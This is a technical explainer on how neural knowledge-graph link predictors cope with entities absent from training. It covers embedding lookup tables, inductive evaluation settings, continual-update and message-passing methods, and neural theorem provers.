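# Do neural link predictors work on entities they were not trained on?

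## What does a link predictor store about each entity, and what happens when a new one arrives?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Such a fact is called a triple, for example (Paris, capitalOf, France). The collection is called a graph because it can be drawn with entities as points and each triple as a labelled arrow from its head to its tail. Examples include Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia; Freebase, an older database of general facts; and WordNet, an English dictionary and thesaurus whose entities are word senses.

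All knowledge graphs have gaps, and link prediction is the task of filling them automatically. Given a triple with one end missing, such as (Paris, capitalOf, ?), a link predictor scores every candidate entity and ranks them. Neural link predictors compute the score from vectors, lists of numbers that training adjusts until true triples score higher than false ones. The classic models store one vector for each entity in the training data, so they have no vectors for the new people, products and films that are added to knowledge graphs every day.

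A graph of six facts is enough to show the problem:

- (Paris, capitalOf, France)
- (Paris, locatedIn, France)
- (Athens, capitalOf, Greece)
- (Claire, bornIn, Paris)
- (Claire, hasNationality, France)
- (John, bornIn, Athens)

There are six entities here and four relations. Two facts are obviously missing: Athens is in Greece, and John is probably Greek. Now somebody adds a seventh fact, (Maria, bornIn, Athens). Maria is an unseen entity, one that is absent from the training data. (Researchers in language processing have the same trouble with new words, and their term for it is "out-of-vocabulary".)

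### One row per entity

An embedding is a learned vector that represents an entity, a relation or a word. Classic link predictors keep their entity embeddings in a lookup table, which *BioBLP* (Daza, Alivanistos and colleagues, 2023) describes as a matrix of embeddings plus an index for retrieving a particular row. With vectors of length two, the table for the six-fact graph has six rows and two columns. If the index puts Athens at row 3, the two numbers in that row, learned in training, are everything the model stores about Athens itself. The row doesn't include the city's name or a list of facts about it.

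A scoring function turns the head's row, the tail's row and a vector for the relation into a single number. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed a very simple one in 2013 under the name TransE. It treats a relation as a shift: for a true triple, the head vector plus the relation vector should land close to the tail vector. The score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

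score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

The order of a multiplication makes no difference, so DistMult gives (France, capitalOf, Paris) exactly the same score as (Paris, capitalOf, France). Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, removed this defect. Their model, ComplEx, keeps the sum but uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part (the "conjugate") and keeps the real part of the result:

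score(h, r, t) = Re(h₁r₁·conj(t₁) + h₂r₂·conj(t₂) + …)

If each vector has a single entry, with head 1, relation i and tail i, the triple scores Re(1 · i · (−i)) = 1 and the reversed triple scores Re(i · i · 1) = −1. The same relation vector can therefore make a triple likely and its reverse unlikely.

Training starts from noise. TransE begins with random numbers in every row. The procedure then draws a batch of true triples and makes a corrupted copy of each by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity from the table, so that (John, bornIn, Athens) might become (John, bornIn, France). The loss for such a pair is

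max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is the distance, γ is a fixed margin and the primes mark the corrupted triple. The loss is zero once the true triple wins by the margin. Until then the gradient, which gives the direction in which each number should move to lower the loss, determines a small correction. Yang and colleagues follow the same recipe with two corrupted copies per true triple. Trouillon and colleagues use a logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−Y · score)), with Y = 1 for true triples and −1 for false ones.

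In all of these schemes, the prediction error on a triple depends on only two rows of the table, the head's and the tail's, so it provides no information about the other rows. If an entity occurs in no training triple and isn't in the table, the corruption step can't draw it either, so training provides no information about it.

The entity table also holds most of the model's parameters. On FB15k, a benchmark that Bordes and colleagues extracted from Freebase, TransE has 14,951 entity vectors and 1,345 relation vectors, each 50 numbers long. Of these roughly 0.81 million numbers, 92 percent belong to particular entities. On their WordNet benchmark, which has 40,943 entities and 18 relations, the share is above 99.9 percent. Only the relation vectors could apply to a new entity, and TransE can't use them to score a link unless both entities have vectors.

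### A row that no gradient reached

Take DistMult with vectors of length two and the query (Athens, capitalOf, ?). Suppose training has produced (1, 0.5) for Athens, (2, −1) for capitalOf and (0.8, 0.2) for Greece. The correct answer then scores

1 × 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1) × 0.2 = 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5.

Now suppose instead that Greece joined the graph only after training. Somebody has to put numbers in its row, and the usual choice is random ones. If the draw happens to be (−0.1, 0.3), the score is

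1 × 2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−1) × 0.3 = −0.2 − 0.15 = −0.35.

The score of −0.35 depends only on the random draw, because no gradient ever reached Greece's row, so it is not evidence against Greece. A draw of (0.9, −0.4) would have scored 2.0, higher than the trained row. If the numbers come from the standard normal distribution, an untrained row's score in this example has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 2.06, so nearly a quarter of all draws would outscore the trained, correct answer. The distribution would be the same if the new entity were a film or a protein. Using longer vectors or a better scoring function doesn't help.

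In software, a new entity can cause an error instead of a meaningless score. Many of these models use PyTorch's *Embedding* as their table. Its documentation describes a store of "embeddings of a fixed dictionary and size", with standard normal numbers as the starting values, and requesting a row past the end of the table raises an error. Daza and colleagues write that in biomedical graphs, too, the mapping from entities to rows has to be complete before training begins, so an entity added later has no defined embedding and the model can't predict any link that involves it.

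One way to add a new entity is to retrain the model from scratch. Kochsiek and Gemulla (2023), in *A Benchmark for Semi-Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, consider this infeasible if new entities keep arriving in a graph as large as theirs, a subset of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million triples in its training set. Continuing training from the existing vectors takes less computation, but *Lifelong Embedding Learning and Transfer for Growing Knowledge Graphs* (2022), which studies graphs that grow in stages, notes that the inherited parameters include nothing for the new entities. Its method builds a starting vector for each new entity from the facts that link it to known entities, and starts from random numbers if there are none.

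This problem has tended not to show up in benchmarks. WN18RR is a standard test set drawn from WordNet, and 210 of its 3,134 test triples (6.7 percent) contain an entity that is absent from the training set, according to the documentation for *load_wn18rr* in AmpliGraph, a link prediction library. The library deletes those triples by default. Kochsiek and Gemulla found similar triples in Wikidata5M, the benchmark they built on, and also removed them. Daza and colleagues arrange their data so that every entity occurs at least once in training. These choices are reasonable, since a table offers no sensible way to score triples with unseen entities, but a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence about new entities.

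A person could often fill the gap using facts already in the graph. *Knowledge Transfer for Out-of-Knowledge-Base Entities* (Hamaguchi, Oiwa and colleagues, 2017) uses the film *Blade Runner* as an example. The film arrives with a single fact, which links it to its source, the novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*. If the graph already records that the novel is science fiction, the film very probably is too.

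### How much of the test graph is new

Whether a model still works depends on what is new at test time and what information comes with it. The inference graph is the set of facts that the model receives at test time and uses to predict missing ones. Researchers distinguish four settings.

| Setting | Entities at test time | Relations at test time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive | all from training | all from training | (Athens, locatedIn, ?) |
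| Semi-inductive | an unseen entity, with facts that link it to trained ones | all from training | given (Maria, bornIn, Athens), the query (Maria, hasNationality, ?) |
| Entity-inductive | all new | all from training | given (Tokyo, capitalOf, Japan), the query (Tokyo, locatedIn, ?) |
| Entity-and-relation-inductive | all new | new | given facts about which drugs treat which illnesses, the query (aspirin, treats, ?) |

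*QORH* (Xu, 2026) defines these settings in set notation. Let V_tr and V_inf be the entities of the training and inference graphs, and R_tr and R_inf their relations. The transductive setting requires V_inf ⊆ V_tr and R_inf ⊆ R_tr. The entity-inductive setting requires V_tr ∩ V_inf = ∅, but the relations are shared. In the hardest setting, some relations in R_inf are missing from R_tr, and in its strictest form the two graphs share no relations either.

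What a link predictor learns can carry over to a graph with no familiar entities. *Improving Inductive Link Prediction Using Hyper-Relational Facts* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. The training graph contains *Good Will Hunting*, the film's director Gus Van Sant and some genres, and the inference graph contains *The Martian*, Ridley Scott and *Blade Runner*. The graphs share no entities, but both contain the pattern that connects a film's director to its genre, so a model that has learned the pattern can apply it to Scott.

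Papers name these settings inconsistently, so anyone comparing them has to check what each term means. Ali and colleagues tabulated eight earlier uses and found different names for one task as well as one name for different tasks. They use "fully-inductive" for new entities with known relations, as do Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt (2022) in *An Open Challenge for Inductive Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs*. Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, use it for new entities and new relations together, although Mikhail Galkin is an author of all three papers. *THOR* (2026) calls the entity-inductive setting "semi-inductive". *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) writes Ind.(e) for new entities and Ind.(e,r) for new entities plus new relations. "Zero-shot" means applying a trained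 model to a new graph without further training, regardless of how much in the graph is new.

TransE, DistMult and ComplEx in their original form work only in the transductive setting, where every entity appears in training. Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt call unseen entities "fundamentally incompatible" with training one vector per entity.

### Two ways to grade a ranking

To test a link predictor, researchers hide some true triples, remove one end of each, and check where the model ranks the correct entity. They usually test each triple twice, once with the tail missing and once with the head missing. The two standard summary figures are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, and Hits@10, which is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top ten. If three queries put the correct answer at ranks 1, 4 and 20, the MRR is (1 + 0.25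 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.43 and Hits@10 is two thirds. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking, so moving a correct answer from rank 2 to rank 1 raises it more than moving one from rank 1,000 to rank 3.

Many queries have several right answers. If the hidden triple is (John, bornIn, Athens) and the model ranks three other people born in Athens above John, a naive count gives John rank 4, even though the other three answers are also correct. Bordes and colleagues therefore introduced filtering, which removes every candidate that would complete a triple already known to be true, except the one under test. John's filtered rank is 1. On FB15k, filtering raises TransE's Hits@10 from 34.9 to 47.1 percent.

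Results on new entities can also mislead when a test ranks few candidates or handles ties badly. Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt point out that an earlier, widely used test ranked the correct entity against only 50 random ones. A random ordering would get a Hits@10 of about 20 percent on that test, but 0.15 percent over the 6,653 entities in the smaller of their own inference graphs. If a model assigns the same vector to every unseen entity, all of them tie, and a program that happens to list the correct one first reports a perfect result. Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt instead use the average of the best and worst possible rank, which would be 3,327 in the 6,653-entity graph.

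Kochsiek and Gemulla tested a variant of ComplEx in which each entity's vector is the sum of its own row and one vector common to all entities. An unseen entity without any facts gets only the common vector, and the MRR for such entities was 0.124. For entities that were in training but had few facts, it was 0.523. The two figures come from different test triples, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the model does on new entities. The model probably gets the 0.124 from the relation alone, since "human" is a good guess for "instance of" whatever the new entity is.

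### Attention and message passing

Most attempts to do better rely on one of two operations. The first is attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the query. A program stores a vector for each of several items, say one per fact, and computes the dot product of each with a vector for the query. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the stored vectors with those weights. Two facts with dot products 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first fact. The calculation works for any number of items, so it suits inputs that change from one query to the next.

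Message passing computes a node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. In one round, each triple around the node yields a "message", a function of the neighbour's vector and the relation. The node's new vector combines its old one with the sum, average or maximum of the messages. After one round Maria's vector depends on Athens, and after two rounds it also depends on Athens's neighbour Greece. Training adjusts the functions, which are specific to relations or shared across the whole network, so they apply equally to entities added after training. But the neighbours need vectors before the first round. If those come from a lookup table, the method can compute a useful vector for a new entity with trained neighbours, but it doesn't work on a graph with no trained entities.

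### Likely facts and entailed facts

The two gaps in the six-fact graph are of different kinds. A set of facts and rules entails another fact if that fact must be true whenever they are. Given the rule that every capital is located in its country, (Athens, capitalOf, Greece) entails (Athens, locatedIn, Greece). An entailment question has a yes-or-no answer, so a program that ranks Greece third among the candidates is wrong.

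If John was born in Athens, the triple (John, hasNationality, Greece) is likely but not certain. Trouillon and colleagues use a similar example to show that many relations are not deterministic, because birth in a Greek city does not always make someone Greek. Link predictors output guesses like this, and the Hits@10 metric gives a correct answer ranked tenth the same credit as one ranked first.

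Which facts count as entailed depends on the rules one accepts. Yang and colleagues extracted from their trained relation vectors the rule that BornInCity(a, b) and CityInCountry(b, c) together imply Nationality(a, c). For anyone who adopts this as a strict rule, John's nationality is an entailed fact, and the derivation is valid even for people whose nationality it gets wrong. A model may therefore do very well at one of these tasks and very badly at the other, so a result on one is weak evidence about the other.

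### The claim of 2019

Ebrahimi, Sarker and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Capability of Memory Networks for Reasoning*, a short workshop paper, argued that neural reasoners are unable to generalize to new domains. They knew of no neural reasoner that could transfer what it had learned from one knowledge base to an unseen one. Their argument has three premises:

1. Neural reasoners depend on a lookup table of entity representations from training, and so have difficulty with any entity outside it.
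2. The repairs known from language processing are "insufficient for transferring purposes". These repairs include character-level embeddings, which build a word's vector from its letters; vectors computed on the spot from a spelling or a text description; copy mechanisms, which reproduce words from the input in the output; and pointer networks, which select a position in the input.
3. The models infer by similarity, meaning the closeness of vectors, and do not deduce.

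These claims are not equally well supported. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx depend on a table by construction, as the score of −0.35 shows. Ebrahimi and colleagues assert the same of neural reasoners in general, but two years earlier Hamaguchi and colleagues had computed vectors for entities outside the table, at least for new entities with links to known ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues also call the language-processing repairs inadequate, but they don't test any of them. They cite a study of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in which success depended heavily on the benchmark. Their own experiments test a network on yes-or-no entailment questions after it renames every entity with an arbitrary symbol, and they don't include a link predictor.

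The claim about similarity is partly about which task the models perform. Ebrahimi and colleagues observe that the names of entities are irrelevant to a deduction, whereas in link prediction the everyday meaning of the labels probably matters, and most embeddings reflect it. This distinction could hold even if the rest of the argument failed, because a model might rank links very well on an entirely new graph without performing any deduction. The following sections therefore test each premise separately.

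## Can a new entity be given a vector from the facts known about it?

When someone adds a film to a graph, it is because they have a fact to record about it, and that fact usually links the film to an entity the model already has a vector for. This is called the semi-inductive setting. It is the easiest version of the problem because only the new entity lacks a vector, and the vectors of the entities around it are usable.

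### A little more training

The simplest repair is to add a row, fill it with random numbers and resume training on the new facts. Take the DistMult example again, in which Greece's untrained row was (−0.1, 0.3) and (Athens, capitalOf, Greece) scored −0.35. Suppose this triple is the one fact that came with Greece. With the logistic loss, one gradient step changes Greece's row by

step size × σ(−score) × (Athens ∘ capitalOf)

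where ∘ means multiplication position by position and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Here Athens ∘ capitalOf is (1 × 2, 0.5 × (−1)) = (2, −0.5), and σ(0.35) is about 0.587. With a step size of 0.5, the row moves from (−0.1, 0.3) to about (0.49, 0.15), and the score rises from −0.35 to about 0.90.

The training step should also improve predictions about Greece that it didn't use, since a model is expected to score a fact higher after training on it. If locatedIn has the vector (1.5, −0.5), the score of (Athens, locatedIn, Greece) rises from −0.225 to about 0.69. The gain carries over because the vectors for capitalOf and locatedIn point in similar directions. If they pointed in opposite directions, the same step would have lowered this score.

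Kochsiek and Gemulla tested this on their Wikidata benchmark. They gave ComplEx a single training step on the new entity's known facts and kept every other vector frozen. The MRR rose from 0.124 with no facts to 0.206 with ten, so the step helped only a little.

Freezing the other rows protects the model's accuracy on the facts it was already trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning instead continues training on the new triples alone and updates all the rows in them. In *Improving Continual Learning of Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Informed Initialization*, Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025) trained TransE on 27,832 triples from Freebase, then fine-tuned it on four small updates with new entities. The updates had 476 triples in all, less than 2 percent of the original number. When the new entities' rows started at random values, Hits@3 on the original graph's test triples fell to 78 percent of its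 earlier value, on average over the updates.

The cause is the random starting point. If the new row is far from where it should be, the loss on its triples is large, and the gradient spreads the correction over the new row and the good rows next to it. Pons and colleagues therefore tried better starting points. One was the average vector of the known members of the entity's class, so that the film *Dune* would start at the average of all films. Another was an estimate from the entity's own facts, which the next subsection explains. These are the MRRs on all test triples, old and new, after the last update:

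| How TransE handled the new entities | MRR |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from random rows | 0.204 |
| Fine-tuning from an estimate based on the entity's facts | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning from class averages | 0.265 |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.302 |

Class averages also worked when combined with incDE, a training method meant to preserve old vectors while a graph grows. The combination scored 0.315, slightly above retraining. It needs a class label for every new entity, which Pons and colleagues took from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

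Updating a model can take much less time than retraining it. *Multi-Faceted Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding for Semantic-Aware Link Prediction* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on eight growing graphs. Its update method freezes the old vectors and learns an extra one for each known entity that occurs in new facts. At query time it gives more weight to the vectors whose facts involve relations similar to the one in the query. On a Freebase graph whose last update brought 469 new entities, retraining took 899 seconds and the update took 46, with practically equal MRRs (0.240 and 0.241).

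The update fell furthest behind retraining on the largest of the eight graphs, which comes from DBpedia and grows from 49,453 entities to 75,672 and from 174 relations to 882. The update reached an MRR of 0.125 there, against 0.190 for retraining. Size may not be the main reason, because the second-largest gap (0.226 against 0.246) is on a much smaller graph whose updates mostly add relations. New relations are perhaps harder to add without retraining than new entities.

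### Computing the vector directly

Even a short update is a training run, and until it finishes the model has no useful prediction for the new entity. Hamaguchi and colleagues wanted to skip it. In their *Blade Runner* example, the network computes the film's vector from that of the novel behind it, in a single round of message passing:

v(e) = average over the known facts of e of ReLU(BN(A_r · v(neighbour)))

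A_r is a learned matrix, with a separate one for each relation and direction. Batch normalisation (BN) rescales the numbers, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. For *Blade Runner* the average has one term, the novel's vector multiplied by the matrix for "based on". The result goes into TransE's scoring function like any other entity vector. During training the network computes the vectors of known entities from their neighbours in the same way, so a new entity at test time needs no special treatment.

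To test this, Hamaguchi and colleagues drew 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 test triples from WordNet11, a dataset with 11 relations. They treated the entities at the heads, the tails or both as unseen, which gave nine datasets. They removed every triple with an unseen entity from the training set, and kept those that linked an unseen entity to a trained one as the known facts about the unseen entity. The task was to judge whether triples were true or false. Half were false, so guessing gets 50 percent.

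The network's accuracy was 87.3 percent on the easiest dataset, which has 348 unseen entities, and 68.2 percent on the hardest, which has 4,963. The same kind of network reached 87.8 percent on the full WordNet11, with no unseen entities, so accuracy barely fell in the easiest case. A plain average of the neighbours' TransE vectors, with no matrices, got 63.0 percent on the easiest dataset and 64.8 percent on the hardest, so the network's lead shrank from 24 points to about 3. Part of the network's drop in accuracy must come from the smaller training set, because the hardest dataset keeps only 57,601 of the original 112,581 training triples.

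More rounds of message passing didn't help. On the full WordNet11, accuracy was 87.8 percent with one round and 87.0 percent with four. Hamaguchi and colleagues believe that the neighbours' vectors already contain the information about more distant entities.

If the neighbours' vectors are that informative, a network may be unnecessary. TransE trains its vectors so that head plus relation lands near tail, and this equation can be solved for whichever entity is missing. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Inductively Representing Out-of-Knowledge-Graph Entities by Optimal Estimation Under Translational Assumptions*, do exactly that:

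- e = t − r, if the new entity is the head of the known fact
- e = h + r, if it is the tail

If a trained TransE model places Athens at (0.6, 0.1) and represents bornIn as (0.5, −0.4), the fact (Maria, bornIn, Athens) gives Maria, a new entity, the vector (0.6, 0.1) − (0.5, −0.4) = (0.1, 0.5). If hasNationality is (0.9, 0.1), the predicted position of her country is (0.1, 0.5) + (0.9, 0.1) = (1.0, 0.6). With Greece at (1.1, 0.6) and France at (0.2, 1.3), the model ranks Greece first without further training.

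Each known fact yields one such estimate, and the method takes a weighted average of them. For link prediction the weight of a fact depends on its relation r and the relation q in the query:

weight ∝ P(r | q) + P(q | r)

P(r | q) is the share of entities with relation q that also have relation r. When the query is about nationality, a birthplace usually gets more weight than a film award.

On a dataset made from FB15k, this closed-form estimate reached an MRR of 0.462, against 0.310 for Hamaguchi and colleagues' 2017 network and 0.394 for LAN, a later network that weights neighbours by attention. On the hardest of the nine WordNet datasets, the estimate scored 74.6 percent and Hamaguchi and colleagues' network scored 68.2. LAN also took about 15 times as long to train in one comparison. With equal weights, however, the estimate's MRR drops to 0.361, below LAN's.

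Solving for the vector works only if the equation has exactly one solution. Dai and colleagues found that it does for TransE and for RotatE, a model in which a relation rotates the head vector and the reverse rotation recovers it. TransH fails this condition because it first projects both entities onto a plane, and infinitely many vectors share the same projection. DistMult has no equation to solve, since a longer vector in a favourable direction always scores higher. Pons and colleagues note that models of this kind would need a strict limit on vector length. A gradient step works for all these models because it needs only a direction in which to move the vector.

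### How many facts are enough?

These results depend heavily on how much is known about the new entity. The method of Dai and colleagues had an MRR of 0.462 when it used all the known facts about each entity, 0.447 with up to 32 facts, 0.386 with up to eight, and 0.246 with a single random fact. Many of the "new" entities in that dataset therefore had more than 32 known facts, which is a lot for an entity just added to a graph.

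Kochsiek and Gemulla object to such benchmarks for this reason. In their own benchmark, every unseen entity comes from the long tail and has 11 to 20 facts in the original graph, of which a model is given at most ten. Besides the single step for ComplEx, they tested a version of DistMult that builds the new vector by averaging over the relations and neighbours in the known facts. The table gives MRRs.

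| Known facts about the new entity | ComplEx, one gradient step | DistMult, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.246 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.206 | 0.333 |
| (trained entities with few facts) | 0.523 | 0.512 |

Averaging gains much more from each extra fact than the gradient step does. Even with ten facts, though, its score is still far below the one in the last row, which comes from different test triples.

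Some facts are also more useful than others. "Instance of human" applies to millions of entities, but a role in *Battlestar Galactica* narrows the possibilities considerably. Kochsiek and Gemulla found that facts with rarer relations gave better predictions. In a model that reads its facts as text, five facts with the rarest relations gave an MRR of 0.290, and five with the most common gave 0.259. Unfortunately, the common ones are probably the first that people enter for a new entity.

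### Gradient descent as message passing

The gradient step and the message-passing network are closely related. In the step for Greece, the row changed by a multiple of Athens ∘ capitalOf, which combines the neighbour's vector with the relation's and so is a message from Athens.

Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *REFACTOR GNNS*, proved that this holds in general. They consider DistMult with a softmax loss, which turns the scores of all candidate tails into probabilities and raises the probability of the correct one. A gradient step on the whole graph then updates each entity v as follows:

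new v = v + α × (sum of the messages from v's neighbours) − β × n(v)

A neighbour w linked to v by relation r sends the message w ∘ r if v is the head of the fact. If v is the tail, the message is (1 − P) × (w ∘ r), where P is the probability the model already gives v as the answer, so the message shrinks as the model learns the fact. The last term, n(v), pushes v away from entities with which it would form wrong triples, and it involves entities that are not v's neighbours. The numbers α and β come from the learning rate. The same derivation works for ComplEx and other smooth scoring functions, with a different formula for the message.

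Each training step carries information one link further, and training runs for many steps, so the finished lookup table is the stored output of a very deep message-passing network. A new entity has no row in the table because it was absent during training.

This suggests making the run short enough to repeat for every new graph. The ReFactor GNN uses the update rule above as its layer, but resets all entity vectors to fixed starting values after every L layers, so they can't accumulate information about particular entities. The only parameters left to train are the relation vectors, which have to give good predictions after just L layers. For a graph with new entities, the model sets the starting values, which can be random numbers, then applies L layers and scores the candidates with DistMult.

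Chen and colleagues first tested the theory without resets. On FB15k-237, a harder version of FB15k, their model got an MRR of 0.33 in the transductive setting, compared with 0.30 for ordinary DistMult. They then tested the version with resets on twelve pairs of graphs in the entity-inductive setting, which is harder than anything above.

On the first FB15k-237 pair, the ReFactor GNN, run for six rounds from random starting values, had a Hits@10 of 0.787 when it ranked the correct answer against 50 random candidates and 0.558 when it ranked all entities. A graph attention network, a standard message-passing design, got 0.401 and 0.048 with the same depth and the same kind of start. Its drop shows that a test with 50 candidates can make a model look much better than a test on all entities does. On the other pairs, the ReFactor GNN's Hits@10 over all entities ranged from 0.44 on a WordNet pair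 to 0.97 on a pair from NELL, a collection of facts that a program gathered from web pages.

The random numbers are probably useful because they serve as arbitrary labels. After a few rounds, each entity's vector is a mixture of the labels around it, so two entities with many common neighbours have similar mixtures. The model learns only how entities are connected, and its trained relation vectors determine how much each kind of link contributes.

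Another option is to start from vectors computed from the entities' descriptions. This raised the full-ranking result on the first FB15k-237 pair from 0.558 to 0.619, but lowered it on the fourth NELL pair from 0.703 to 0.417.

### Borrowing the vector of a similar entity

Random labels don't indicate an entity's type, but its relations often do. For example, something with a birthplace is almost certainly a person. Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues (2026), in *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, use these relations to choose the starting vector. Their method, MGIL, describes each entity by a profile of zeros and ones, with two positions per relation. The first is 1 if the entity is the head of any fact with that relation, and the second is 1 if it is the tail of one.

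Entities with the same profile form a group. Two groups are neighbours if any fact links a member of one to a member of the other, and message passing over this smaller graph produces one vector per group. Each entity starts with its group's vector, which further rounds of message passing over the entity's own facts refine. TransE's formula then scores the triples. The model trains on 10,000 small samples of the graph with shuffled entity numbers, so it can't rely on any entity's identity.

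In the six-fact graph, John's only fact is that he was born in Athens. When Maria is added with the same single fact, her profile is identical to his, so she starts from the vector of John's group. If no profile matches exactly, MGIL uses the group whose profile differs in the fewest positions.

This can go badly wrong when few facts are known. Suppose a new graph contains only (Tokyo, locatedIn, Japan). Tokyo's profile has a single 1 and differs in two positions from each of the profiles of Paris, John and Greece, so a city, a person and a country are equally good matches. Only the later rounds over Tokyo's own facts could correct a bad choice, and Tokyo has only one fact.

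The grouping also compresses some graphs much more than others. In the first WordNet training graph, 2,746 entities fall into 128 groups. In CoDEx-M, a graph based on Wikidata, 8,362 entities form 7,467 groups, so most entities have a profile of their own.

Khani and colleagues tested MGIL on the same twelve pairs of graphs that Chen and colleagues used. The table gives Hits@10 against 50 random candidates for three of them. GraIL and NBFNet are earlier models that keep no entity vectors.

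| Model | WN18RR, pair 1 | FB15k-237, pair 1 | NELL-995, pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraIL | 0.825 | 0.642 | 0.732 |
| NBFNet | 0.948 | 0.834 | not tested |
| ReFactor GNN, six rounds, random start | 0.885 | 0.787 | 0.927 |
| MGIL | 0.849 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

MGIL does better than the ReFactor GNN on the Freebase and NELL pairs but worse on the WordNet pair, possibly because WordNet has only about ten relations, so profiles there contain little information. Khani and colleagues leave NBFNet, which is well ahead on the WordNet pair, out of their comparison on these twelve pairs.

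Khani and colleagues also report that MGIL does much better than NBFNet on stricter splits, for instance with a Hits@10 of 70.1 percent against 43.6 on CoDEx-M. These figures are hard to interpret because they copied the competitors' results from an earlier publication, ranked MGIL's answers against 50 sampled candidates, and acknowledge that the number of candidates may vary between methods. The size of the lead is unknown until someone runs both models under one protocol.

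### No facts, or no familiar neighbours

No method that works from facts alone can give a useful vector to an entity with no facts, because there is nothing to average, no equation to solve and no gradient to follow. MGIL would still return a vector, because even a profile of all zeros has a nearest group. In the six-fact graph, the nearest groups are John's and Greece's, but only because each has just one relation. A class average can still help if somebody has recorded the entity's class, but the class is itself a fact about the entity. Otherwise the information has to come from outside the graph, for example from the entity's name or a description.

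A graph that shares no entity with the training data is a different problem, and some of these methods can handle it. *Generalizing to Unseen Elements*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), separates methods that transfer knowledge from seen entities to new ones linked to them from methods that encode only information independent of particular entities. The network of Hamaguchi and colleagues belongs to the first group. They removed from their datasets any candidate entity without a link to a trained one, and they discarded facts between two unseen entities. The closed-form estimate has the same limit, since t − r is meaningless if t has no trained vector. If Tokyo and Japan both had random vectors, a gradient step on (Tokyo, capitalOf, Japan) would pull each towards a multiple of the other's noise.

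The ReFactor GNN and MGIL belong to the second group. Their results on graphs full of entities not seen in training are evidence against the first premise of Ebrahimi and colleagues, that neural reasoners depend on a table of trained entities. Both models still need relations seen in training, because the ReFactor GNN has a trained vector for each relation and MGIL has two positions in its profile for each. Neither can use a fact with a new relation, just as TransE could not use a new entity.

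## Do neural theorem provers, which reason by similarity, escape the problem?

Ebrahimi and colleagues' third premise was that neural reasoners infer from the similarity of vectors and do not deduce. Neural theorem provers are a good test of this premise because they do some of both. They search for a proof of each fact by applying rules, as a logic program does, but they compare vectors to decide whether two symbols match. They also keep a table with a row for every entity, as TransE does, so one might expect them to fail on new entities in the same way.

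### Soft matching

Prolog, a programming language based on logic, answers queries by backward chaining, which means starting from the fact to be proved and working back to known facts. Suppose a graph contains (Abe, fatherOf, Homer) and (Homer, parentOf, Bart), and there is one rule:

(X, fatherOf, Z) and (Z, parentOf, Y) imply (X, grandfatherOf, Y)

X, Y and Z are variables, which can stand for any entity. Prolog proves (Abe, grandfatherOf, Bart) as follows:

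1. It compares the query with the known facts and finds no identical one.
2. It compares the query with the rule's conclusion. They match if X is Abe and Y is Bart.
3. The rule's conditions become new goals, (Abe, fatherOf, Z) and (Z, parentOf, Bart).
4. The first goal matches the first fact if Z is Homer. The second goal is then (Homer, parentOf, Bart), which is a known fact, so the proof is complete.

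Unification means matching two triples and filling in the variables. In Prolog it either succeeds or fails. The query (Abe, grandpaOf, Bart) fails because no fact or rule contains the symbol grandpaOf.

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replaced this yes-or-no comparison with a graded one, often called soft unification. Two symbols a and b with vectors θ_a and θ_b match to the degree

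similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖θ_a − θ_b‖)

which is 1 if the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Variables work as they do in Prolog, so a variable takes on whatever symbol it meets, at no cost to the score. The score of a proof is the lowest similarity anywhere in it, and the score of a query is that of its best proof. In his doctoral thesis, Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, explains the choice of the minimum. Every match in a proof has to succeed, and multiplying the similarities would express this too, but would probably make training unstable for long proofs.

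Now take the query that defeated Prolog, (Abe, grandpaOf, Bart), and suppose that training has produced these distances:

- grandpaOf to grandfatherOf 0.1, to fatherOf 1.0 and to parentOf 1.2
- Homer to Bart 0.5 and to Abe 0.8

The three most obvious proofs are then:

| Proof | Similarities below 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| through the rule | grandpaOf–grandfatherOf 0.905 | 0.905 |
| direct match with (Abe, fatherOf, Homer) | grandpaOf–fatherOf 0.368, Bart–Homer 0.607 | 0.368 |
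| direct match with (Homer, parentOf, Bart) | Abe–Homer 0.449, grandpaOf–parentOf 0.301 | 0.301 |

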